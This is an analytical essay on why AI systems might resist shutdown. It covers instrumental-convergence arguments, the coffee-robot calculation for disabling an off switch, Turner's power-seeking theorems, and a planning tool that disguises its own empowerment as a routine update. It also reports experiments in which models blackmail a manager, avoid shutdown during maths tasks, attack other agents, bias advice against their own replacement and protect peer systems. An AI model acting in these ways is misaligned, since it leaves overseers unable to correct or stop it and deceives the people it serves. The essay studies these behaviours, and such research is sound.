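The reply fails if the system can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose a chatbot gets a reward of 1 for each approved answer, and its developer adds up the rewards over each conversation. A chatbot that solves the user's problem in five answers, with 80% approval, gets a total of 4. One that drags the conversation out to ten answers gets 6, even if approval falls to 60%. Training on the total would teach the chatbot to keep people talking. If the developer rewarded the average instead, the quicker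 chatbot would score higher, with 0.8 against 0.6.

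## Self-protection as a step toward another goal

Training can teach a chatbot to drag out conversations by rewarding it when they last. A system that plans might try to keep running without being rewarded for it. If it is pursuing a goal that takes time, it can work out that it will fail if someone switches it off first. Staying on is then an instrumental subgoal, meaning one it pursues because it helps with another goal. This is the main reply to the argument that drives come only from evolution, because it requires neither an inherited instinct nor a reward for survival.

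### A robot that only wants to play chess

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from change, protect itself from harm and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so by its own standard, letting someone unplug it would be very bad. Omohundro expected it to resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful.

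Unlike real chess programs, the systems Omohundro had in mind pursue a goal by acting in the world and know enough about it to understand what an off switch does.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim instrumental convergence. A few intermediate aims would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Self-preservation is one of these aims only if the final goal extends some way into the future. Bostrom also expected software to put less weight on its own survival than on keeping its goal. Stopping a program does little harm to its goal if a copy with the same goal carries on, but a copy with a different goal wouldn't help.

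Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word was misleading, since people have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with most of their plans. A subgoal like this lasts only while it is useful, whereas an animal's fear of death doesn't depend on its other goals.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of this argument in the 2019 Facebook thread *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a model that specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button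 that switches off the person. Russell said that the best solution necessarily includes pressing the button, though nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

In a milder version with invented numbers, the coffee is worth 1. If the robot goes straight to fetch it, there is a 5% chance that someone switches the robot off on the way, so the expected reward is 0.95. The robot could instead disable its off switch first, which delays the coffee by one step and, with a discount factor of 0.99, reduces the reward to 0.99. A robot that maximises its expected reward will therefore disable the switch.

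A designer can reverse this by subtracting a penalty for disabling the switch. Any penalty above 0.04 is enough, because 0.99 minus the penalty is then less than 0.95. But the penalty needed depends on the situation:

| Situation | Goes straight for coffee | Disables the switch first | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coffee, 0.5% risk of shutdown | 0.995 | 0.99 | None |
| One coffee, 5% risk | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
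| One coffee, 20% risk | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Coffee after coffee without end, 5% risk each time | About 16 | 99 | About 83 |

The first row shows that "however small" is true only if the robot loses nothing by protecting itself. Here the delay means a 1% loss, so a smaller risk isn't worth removing. In the last row, a robot that is shut down loses every later coffee as well as the present one, so its incentive to protect itself is about 2,000 times as strong as for a single coffee with the same risk.

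The penalty also has to cover the right actions. If it applies only to disabling the switch, and the robot can lock the kitchen door in one step instead, locking the door is still worth 0.99.

### What LeCun, Zador and Russell disagreed about

LeCun first answered that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and anyone can turn it off. A simple calculation supports this for a single coffee. Bostrom had pointed out in a footnote that an agent told to make just 32 paperclips might keep checking that it had really made 32, and keep gathering resources for further checks, if checking had no downside. But if the coffee robot is 99% sure that it brought the right drink, staying on to check is worth at most 1% of the value of bringing the right drink, so a very small penalty for staying on would make it stop.

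LeCun is mostly right about bounded tasks, but his answer doesn't help during the task. Someone who sees the robot about to spill hot coffee on a child needs the switch to work before the coffee is delivered. His answer also doesn't help with a robot whose job is to keep the office supplied indefinitely.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) mentions that continued operation may also not be useful when a second system can take over. Suppose an identical robot will deliver the coffee one step late if someone switches off the first. Going straight for the coffee is then worth 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.9995, which is more than disabling the switch is worth, even if disabling it carries no penalty.

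Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best solution in practice, because they might retaliate or build robots solely to protect humans from other robots. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural choice. The calculation can include the risk that people respond. If tampering with the switch carries a probability r that people notice and permanently stop the robot, tampering is worth 0.99 × (1 − r), which is less than 0.95 once r is above about 4%.

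Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in the problem as he defined it. One example is enough to support his claim that a system can have a reason to protect itself without a survival instinct, but Zador was arguing about how often real robots would be in that position, which one example can't show. The protection Zador relied on also gets weaker as robots get better at avoiding detection. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, but Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things to avoid.

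LeCun's main answer was to include safeguard terms in the objective, like the penalty above, and to have some way to add more if the first ones proved inadequate. He thought this would be easier than governing people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Russell doubted that anyone could write down the right objective in advance. His examples of wrong objectives already in use included Facebook's click-through target and the pursuit of profit by fossil-fuel companies, which he said had foreseen global warming decades ago and outwitted everyone else.

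The Facebook case is not evidence of self-protection, since nobody reported that the recommender resisted when the company dropped the target. LeCun added that Facebook later also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

Engineers might not be able to do the same with a more capable system, because, as Bostrom argues, it would have a reason to protect its current goals. Suppose the office plans to reprogram the coffee robot to fetch tea. By the robot's present score, fetching tea is worth nothing, the same as being switched off, so a 5% chance of reprogramming gives it as much reason to interfere as a 5% chance of shutdown. LeCun's repair mechanism works as long as the system can't reach it, or doesn't plan far enough ahead to have a reason to interfere.

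Yoshua Bengio said the disagreement was about whether people can handle the gap between the objective they write and what they actually want. He thought it reasonable to expect that they eventually could, but he wasn't sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. This probably oversimplifies their disagreement, because Russell also seems to have thought the chance was lower. Bengio also worried that one careless or greedy person could release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one, a risk that neither side's argument covers.

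### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner was already working on a mathematical version of the argument when the Facebook debate took place. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) held the environment fixed and studied the best behaviour across all the rewards a designer might choose.

In the simplest case, an agent can end up in one of three final states, where it stays forever. It can be switched off, in room A or in room B. It maximizes only its average reward over the long run, so what happens on the way doesn't matter. If the three states have rewards of 5, 3 and 1, there are six ways to assign them, and being switched off gets the 5 in only two. In the other four, the best policy avoids shutdown. With 100 final states, each with a different reward, shutdown is best in only 1% of the arrangements.

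In the theorem, "most" refers to all the ways of reassigning any given reward function's rewards to different states. If shutdown is a single state with no exit, and the agent could settle permanently in at least two other states, then more of these arrangements favour ending up somewhere else than favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. So most reward functions favour not dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

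The result depends on the system valuing rewards beyond the next state. With a discount factor of 0, only the reward in the next state counts, and shutdown is as likely to be best as any other single next state. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a myopic system to avoid shutdown.

It also assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe and an exactly optimal policy. It doesn't cover people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that when future rewards count almost as much as present ones, optimal policies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they didn't prove it. They also acknowledged that designers don't pick rewards at random.

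*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects to predicting an agent's behavior by counting the states it could end up in. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If there are 98 of these and two rooms, the best place to end up is in Dreamland in 98% of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there voluntarily, and the shutdown problem would be solved. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would more likely notice that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. In that case, we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the original conclusion about shutdown relied on that number.

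This seems a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't affect Russell's example, because the coffee robot's reason for disabling its off switch comes from one particular goal and doesn't depend on counting goals.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow also considered agents with randomly selected desires, using decision theory. According to Thorstad, Gallow too found that these agents tend to keep their options open, but argued that taking power from humanity might close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

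### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner later came to doubt that the theorem applied to trained systems as the paper had suggested. The paper treats a reward function as a description of what the agent wants. In policy gradient training, though, the reward only determines how strongly the system's recent behavior is reinforced. A system trained this way need not represent the reward or try to get more of it, just as a person who learned to enjoy vegetables through praise need not seek praise as an adult.

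Turner eventually told a critic that thinking about optimal policies at all had been misguided. According to a footnote in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, rewards describe a trained agent's goals fairly well in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and badly in others. Turner still thought the theorems were informative about systems that choose actions for their results, such as how many paperclips each action would produce.

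Two later results were attempts to close the gap. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and considered a range of decision-making methods, including random ones and ones learned from experience. Their version requires, roughly, that changing the system's goal can redirect its choices.

The other, by Krakovna and Kramar, concerns goals that a system learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes their conclusion that an agent which learns a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Suppose nobody ever touched the coffee robot's switch during training. "Fetch coffee" and "fetch coffee, but let people switch you off" would then have earned exactly the same rewards, so training gave no reason to prefer the second. The argument assumes that training picks at random among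 the goals that fit, and it concerns standard reinforcement learning, not language models. A language model begins with a great deal of human text, which makes some goals much more likely than others. (The same text includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, which complicates tests of whether such models protect themselves.)

Thorstad makes a related point about agents with more than one goal. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the more general point that self-preservation can help with one goal without helping with an agent's final goals taken together. The penalty in the coffee example works this way by giving the robot a second goal.

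Thorstad thinks language models already weigh several considerations. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This makes the crudest stories about machines that follow their goals literally less plausible, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do while carrying out a task. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring had also considered whether to preserve the safeguards.

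### Plans that include the planner

This argument concerns systems that act, and *The Resource Frame* criticizes many discussions for dropping this condition and applying the argument to anything sufficiently intelligent. A tool could do the coffee calculation for somebody else's robot, find that 0.99 is more than 0.95, and display the result. It would have reasoned about disabling the robot's switch without having any reason to protect its own.

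But a tool's recommendations can lead to actions too. Armstrong, one of the designers of the counterfactual oracle, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that this gives even a pure planning tool a route to agency. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan could be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. It could happen as a side effect, or the plan could involve people constantly consulting the tool and always following its recommendations.

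Suppose a bakery asks for a plan to halve the amount of bread it throws away. The tool considers four plans, with these invented chances:

| Plan | Works if the owner adopts it | Owner adopts it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff follow a printed baking chart | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Staff ask the tool every morning how much to bake | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| The owner connects the tool to the ovens and lets it decide | 85% | 50% | 42.5% |
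| The same connection, described as a routine update | 85% | 90% | 76.5% |

If the search scores only how well a plan would work once adopted, the two plans that make the tool an agent tie for the highest score. Armstrong is right that such a search can recommend making the tool an agent even if it wasn't one before. But this score does not reward the tool for hiding anything. Karnofsky's display step would let the owner see the connection to the ovens and refuse it.

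If the search instead scores each plan by the chance that bread waste actually falls, it has to include the owner's reaction. The plan that is honest about the connection then ranks last, and the plan that disguises it ranks first. If the disguised plan weren't on the list, the plan to have staff consult the tool every morning would rank first. The tool now chooses its report for what the report will make someone do, so it has a tendency to act on the world even though it produces only text.

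Yudkowsky discussed this second kind of score in his reply to Karnofsky. He argued that "explain the plan to the user" is much harder to specify than it sounds. If the software chooses explanations so that the user's beliefs turn out accurate, it may give a gloomy report that the user then makes true, as in the example of the patient. If it chooses them for good results, it may give a false explanation that leads the user to do the right thing. If it chooses them for the user's happiness, it may recommend drugs. He also doubted that people could check the plans of a very capable tool. If it produced a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody could confirm by inspection that the protein would fold as predicted.

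A search for the best plan will therefore select one that makes the tool an agent against its owner's wishes only if two conditions hold. The search must include plans that use the tool itself, and it must score reports by what happens after someone reads them. Map software meets neither condition, because its search covers only roads and a route gets the same score whether or not anyone drives it.

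A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to do some finite thing "and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop applies to the suggesting, so the tool can obey it and still suggest a plan that sets an agent running. That is correct, though an owner could also require the plan itself to end, or rule out plans that give the tool new powers. In the bakery example, ruling out every plan that uses the tool again leaves only the printed chart and makes the plan 25 percentage points less effective, which many owners would not accept.

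Another comment on the post gives an example of how the same kind of search can work against the tool's survival. In it, a machine has two modules, each for a different kind of problem. Someone asks it to solve a problem of the first kind as cheaply as possible, so it sells the second module on eBay. A planner that counts itself among the available resources may recommend expanding itself, dismantling itself or leaving itself alone, depending on which best serves the goal.

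A planning tool would gain from protecting itself only in narrower conditions. Suppose the bakery is considering replacing it with another program. If the replacement would do the job equally well, a report that persuades the owner not to switch gains nothing. If the plan has a 75% chance of working with the present tool and 60% with the replacement, such a report could raise the chance of success by up to 15 percentage points, but the tool's search would count that gain only if it scored the owner's reaction to the report.

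Developers could create such a search without explicitly programming it. If they train a planner by reinforcement learning and reward it when customers' projects succeed, the reward depends on whether customers adopt its plans. Training then favours persuasive reports as well as good plans. If experts instead score the plans before anyone acts on them, as in MONA, the customer's reaction doesn't affect the reward, but the planner may still learn to persuade the experts.

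## Tendencies learned from human writing

A language model can write like someone who wants to survive without pursuing any goal, because it learned to write by predicting the words of people who wanted to survive. A planner, by contrast, has a reason to protect itself only if it is pursuing a goal.

### Predicting people who want things

Suppose a model's training text contains many stories in which engineers come to switch off a computer, and the computer resists in 80% of them. The model's average loss at that point in the story is lowest, about 0.50, when it gives resistance a probability of 0.8. If it gave resistance a probability of 0.05, its average loss would be about 2.41. Gradient descent therefore pushes the model toward 0.8. When someone later asks it to continue a similar story, the computer will resist in about 80% of its continuations.

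Most of the text that models are trained on has nothing to do with computers. People write to ask for promotions, haggle over rent, take revenge and beg doctors to keep them alive. Models learn from this writing how people who value power, resources and their own lives tend to think, and *The Resource Frame* calls this route the "mimicry channel".

Evolution made people afraid of dying, and a model can learn from what frightened people write. This takes only ordinary gradient descent on a fixed collection of text, with no population, offspring or reward. A system can therefore pick up habits that evolution produced in people, even if the system itself did not evolve.

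Training on fixed text can't favour an answer for its effect on a reader, but many of the original writers chose their words to affect readers. A model that is good at predicting begging letters has learned what tends to move people, and it can write a new letter to suit a new reader. Whether a chatbot tailors its words in this way without being asked depends partly on which character it is writing as. Developers train it to write as a helpful assistant, but people have also written a great deal about AI assistants, including many that turn on their owners.

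A model that resists shutdown in an experiment may be copying a character from its training text, avoiding an interruption to its task, or showing a habit that reinforcement learning strengthened. More than one of these explanations can be true.

### What models read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that were trained on similar web text but different text about AI. It tested them on 4,174 questions that each put an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offered two actions, one of them bad. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would help the assistant pursue many possible goals.

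| What the model read | Bad choices, on questions the added text covered | Bad choices, on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus accounts of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus accounts of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

None of these models had gone through reinforcement learning, so the differences must come from their training text. The effect lasted through identical further training. The model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AI then made bad choices 9% of the time when prompted to be honest and harmless, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

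The evidence that accounts of AI behaving badly cause bad behaviour is weaker than the evidence that accounts of AI behaving well prevent it. Random choice would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so a score of 45% may partly reflect near-random answers from a small model. The extra accounts of bad AI made no difference on questions they didn't cover, and after further training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text.

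### The blackmail test

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study, Anthropic gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that a manager planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

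The scenario was far from typical. Fortune (2025) explains that in a similar test from Opus 4's safety report, the model's only two real options were to accept its replacement or try blackmail. According to the report, the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had them.

The models' written reasoning often resembles the coffee robot's. One model with the goal of serving American interests wrote that it had to act because it could no longer serve them if it were decommissioned. But a computer in a film might give the same reason, so this reasoning doesn't settle whether the model was pursuing its goal or playing a part. Removing the goal conflict doesn't settle it either. In other versions of the experiment, a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals could each trigger harmful behaviour without the other.

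In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later considered three possible sources of the behaviour. Training meant to make the model well behaved might have rewarded the wrong thing, training on other tasks might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned from text. They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail test the model used tools on its own.

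Several controls support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it was continuing a character. Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers also found that models' behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. In a public statement quoted by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

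This is good evidence that imitation played a part, but it doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as another cause. The runs that Kutasov and colleagues tracked used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so they can't show what happens when a company rewards a model for finishing long jobs. Good stories might also suppress a habit that came from somewhere else, so their success doesn't show what caused it. The results from Tice and colleagues help answer this second objection, because removing text about AI reduced bad choices without adding any good examples.

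### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else.

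Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply:

| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it should comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
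| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down after handing in its answers | 100% |

The last row is the most useful control because the model stopped resisting shutdown once it had finished the maths. We would expect this if it was avoiding an interruption to its task, but not if it had a standing drive to survive. Mentioning that it would be wiped and replaced, a familiar threat in science fiction, also did not make it act like a character who resists. The best explanation is that the model was trying to finish the maths, and Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance mainly to something like a drive to complete the task.

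Reinforcement learning may have given the models their strong tendency to finish tasks, since companies use it to reward completed work. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training, which neither team did. In some runs, the model may also have treated the test as a puzzle to solve. Of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and did not comply, a third included text suggesting that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

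Each of Gemini's perfect scores comes from 1,000 runs. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000 runs.

A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the result supports the usual worry about instrumental subgoals. The reader argued that the model had worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that it obeyed clear instructions only because it currently gives them more weight. The reply was that reasoning "this shutdown will stop this task" is narrower than a general habit of staying on, which a model might acquire through reinforcement learning. The experiment supports only the narrow version, but the objector thought the worry holds without a general habit, because a model that reasons this way in every long task will often have a reason to resist shutdown.

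*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the maths task involved no significant harm and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 is fair for the results after the instructions were made clear. Before that, o3 and GPT-5 also avoided shutdown most of the time, and real users often give unclear instructions.

### Agents running out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents with no assigned task on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, an older simulation of creatures competing for food. The agents used energy with every step and died when it ran out. They could collect more, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

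In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% when the researchers added a sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game.

Masumori and Ikegami took this drop as a sign that GPT-4o had a survival instinct and wasn't just playing a game. Imitation would explain the drop at least as well, because the added sentence gives the model a different character to portray. Each condition also probably had only six trials, since the percentages are all multiples of one sixth. If the game sentence made no difference, a gap at least as large as five attacks versus one would still arise by chance about 8% of the time.

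The agents had no assigned task, so their attacks are hard to explain as a subgoal of one. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed reasoning about survival from human writing, which is full of it. The prompt probably helped bring this out, since it included a statement that the agents could die, an option to kill and a request for their "thoughts and feelings". But imitation doesn't explain why eight models that were presumably trained on much of the same writing behaved so differently. Their later training may have taught them to play different characters.

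In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. All but one of the models always headed for it when the path was safe. When the route crossed a lethal poison zone, GPT-4o and three others obeyed only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went every time. The agents that turned back may have put survival above the task, or they may have expected to die before reaching the treasure, since the prompt said that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon". A test with poison that took effect only after the agent had collected the treasure would distinguish the two explanations.

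### Advice about one's own replacement

Most of these experiments had models take actions, but a model can also protect itself through advice. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often each model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second, even though the figures were the same both times.

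Thirteen of the 23 models showed this bias more than 40% of the time. They cited the cost and risk of switching when they were the current system, but dismissed the same concerns when they were the replacement. The bias often persisted when the current system was a known security risk. A company that followed this advice would keep the worse product, even though the model had only answered a question.

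To check whether the models were simply arguing for whichever side they were on, Migliarini and colleagues also asked them to judge as outsiders. The models' answers as the replacement mostly agreed with their answers as outsiders, but the most biased models' answers as the current system often didn't. The models were therefore mainly defending the role they already held, as people often do when a boss proposes replacing them.

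The results depended heavily on the prompt. One version of the open model Qwen3-30B showed the bias 76.6% of the time. This fell to 67.9% when the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the old system, and to 32.1% when the prompt included an instruction to accept replacement. Another version, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning for reasoning, showed the bias 33.2% of the time before any of these prompt changes. So reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen self-preservation, although a model that reasons at length may also be better at recognising a test. Telling this version that it was being evaluated reduced its bias to 19.7%.

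Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the bias only 3.5% of the time. But in a follow-up using real products' scores, it accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with worse results. Its low rate of bias may therefore reflect a habit of accepting replacement more than careful judgement.

A description of itself can also lead a model to protect itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports on models that learned only statements about what they were, with no goal and no examples of self-protection. They then chose to protect whatever the statements identified as their "self", and some chose to pass it on to a successor against the operator's instructions. If the models had no goal, their self-protection can't be explained as a subgoal. But the researchers used a small set of training text and a single random seed, and the models only picked answers in imagined scenarios.

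In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate single replies explaining why their continued operation mattered. The models then argued against shutdown in new conversations of up to eight turns. One transcript scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though the model neither refused to shut down nor deceived anyone. Training on examples alone can therefore teach a model to argue against its own shutdown, without any reward for succeeding.

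Models sometimes protect other AI systems too. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a system it had worked well with. Their prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. In separate work, Google DeepMind found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when the prompts left out such language, so an assigned goal seems to matter more for some of these behaviours than for others.

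According to Fortune (2026), the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team suggested that models may be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones or strangers, but also mentioned "something resembling AI solidarity". When other researchers repeated the experiment, they found no significant difference between how far models went to protect an AI facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal. This favours loyalty to colleagues, copied from people, over solidarity among AIs as the explanation.

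The presence of another AI can also change how often a model acts to preserve itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, adding a peer to the scenario raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. A model's rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scenario in which it was measured.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which means that the evidence points toward the behaviour but has serious limitations, not that the behaviour is unlikely. None of the studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use.

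### Does it matter if the deception is only apparent?

Drexler thinks learned patterns depend on context and are easier to change than animal drives. The experiments clearly support the first claim, since a sentence about a game or a note about priorities can change what a model does.

Developers have also changed these patterns, although not always easily. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values, it fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations, so its low blackmail score did not show that the problem was solved.

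Boudry thinks "deception" is the wrong word for such behaviour. He argues that an AI that declares undying love only appears to have romantic feelings, and that a model that misleads someone likewise only appears to deceive, because it has no self-interest for deception to serve. He accepts that the appearance can be worrying.

Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. They are right about the effect on the person deceived. A program that tells a lonely man it loves him may get his savings even if it feels nothing. The manager in the blackmail test would face the same choice whether the model wanted to survive or was continuing the scenario as if it were a thriller.

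The distinction matters more for what happens afterwards. Müller and colleagues fear that a system could turn such leverage into further abilities. To do so, it would have to follow one success with another, perhaps weeks later in a different conversation. A character that lasts only for one conversation would not do this, but an agent with a lasting memory might, because its notes about the first success would prompt it to continue in the same role. The danger of a borrowed pattern therefore depends partly on whether people deploy the model as a chatbot or as a long-running agent.

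### Telling a borrowed pattern from a drive

A copied character, a subgoal and a standing drive can all make a model resist shutdown, but they should respond differently when an experimenter changes the situation:

| Change to the test | Copied character | Subgoal of the task | Standing drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | May still resist | Stops resisting | Still resists |
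| An equally good system will finish the task | May still resist | Stops resisting | Still resists |
| The shutdown notice is dull and technical | Resists less | Still resists | Still resists |
| The model plays someone who accepts death calmly | Resists less | Still resists | Still resists |

Gemini's behaviour in the maths test matches the subgoal column in the one row that DeepMind tried. GPT-4o's response to the game sentence looks more like a copied character. None of these experiments found a model that kept resisting through all four changes. Such persistence would be good evidence of a standing drive, especially if the model gave up something else it normally pursues to stay on, and found a new method when the first one failed. The test would also have to look like ordinary work, since a model with such a drive might comply whenever it recognised an experiment.

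Reinforcement learning has no column because it could strengthen any of these tendencies. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training on long, rewarded tasks.

Training can also reinforce a pattern copied from human writing because of its effect on people. Suppose a chatbot was trained on many break-up letters, and in one of every 1,000 conversations about cancelling a subscription, it pleads with the customer to stay. At first this is only imitation. If the company then trains the chatbot with a reward whenever a customer stays, and pleading works, the pleading will become more common. The words still come from human writing, but the chatbot now uses them so often because they get customers to stay.
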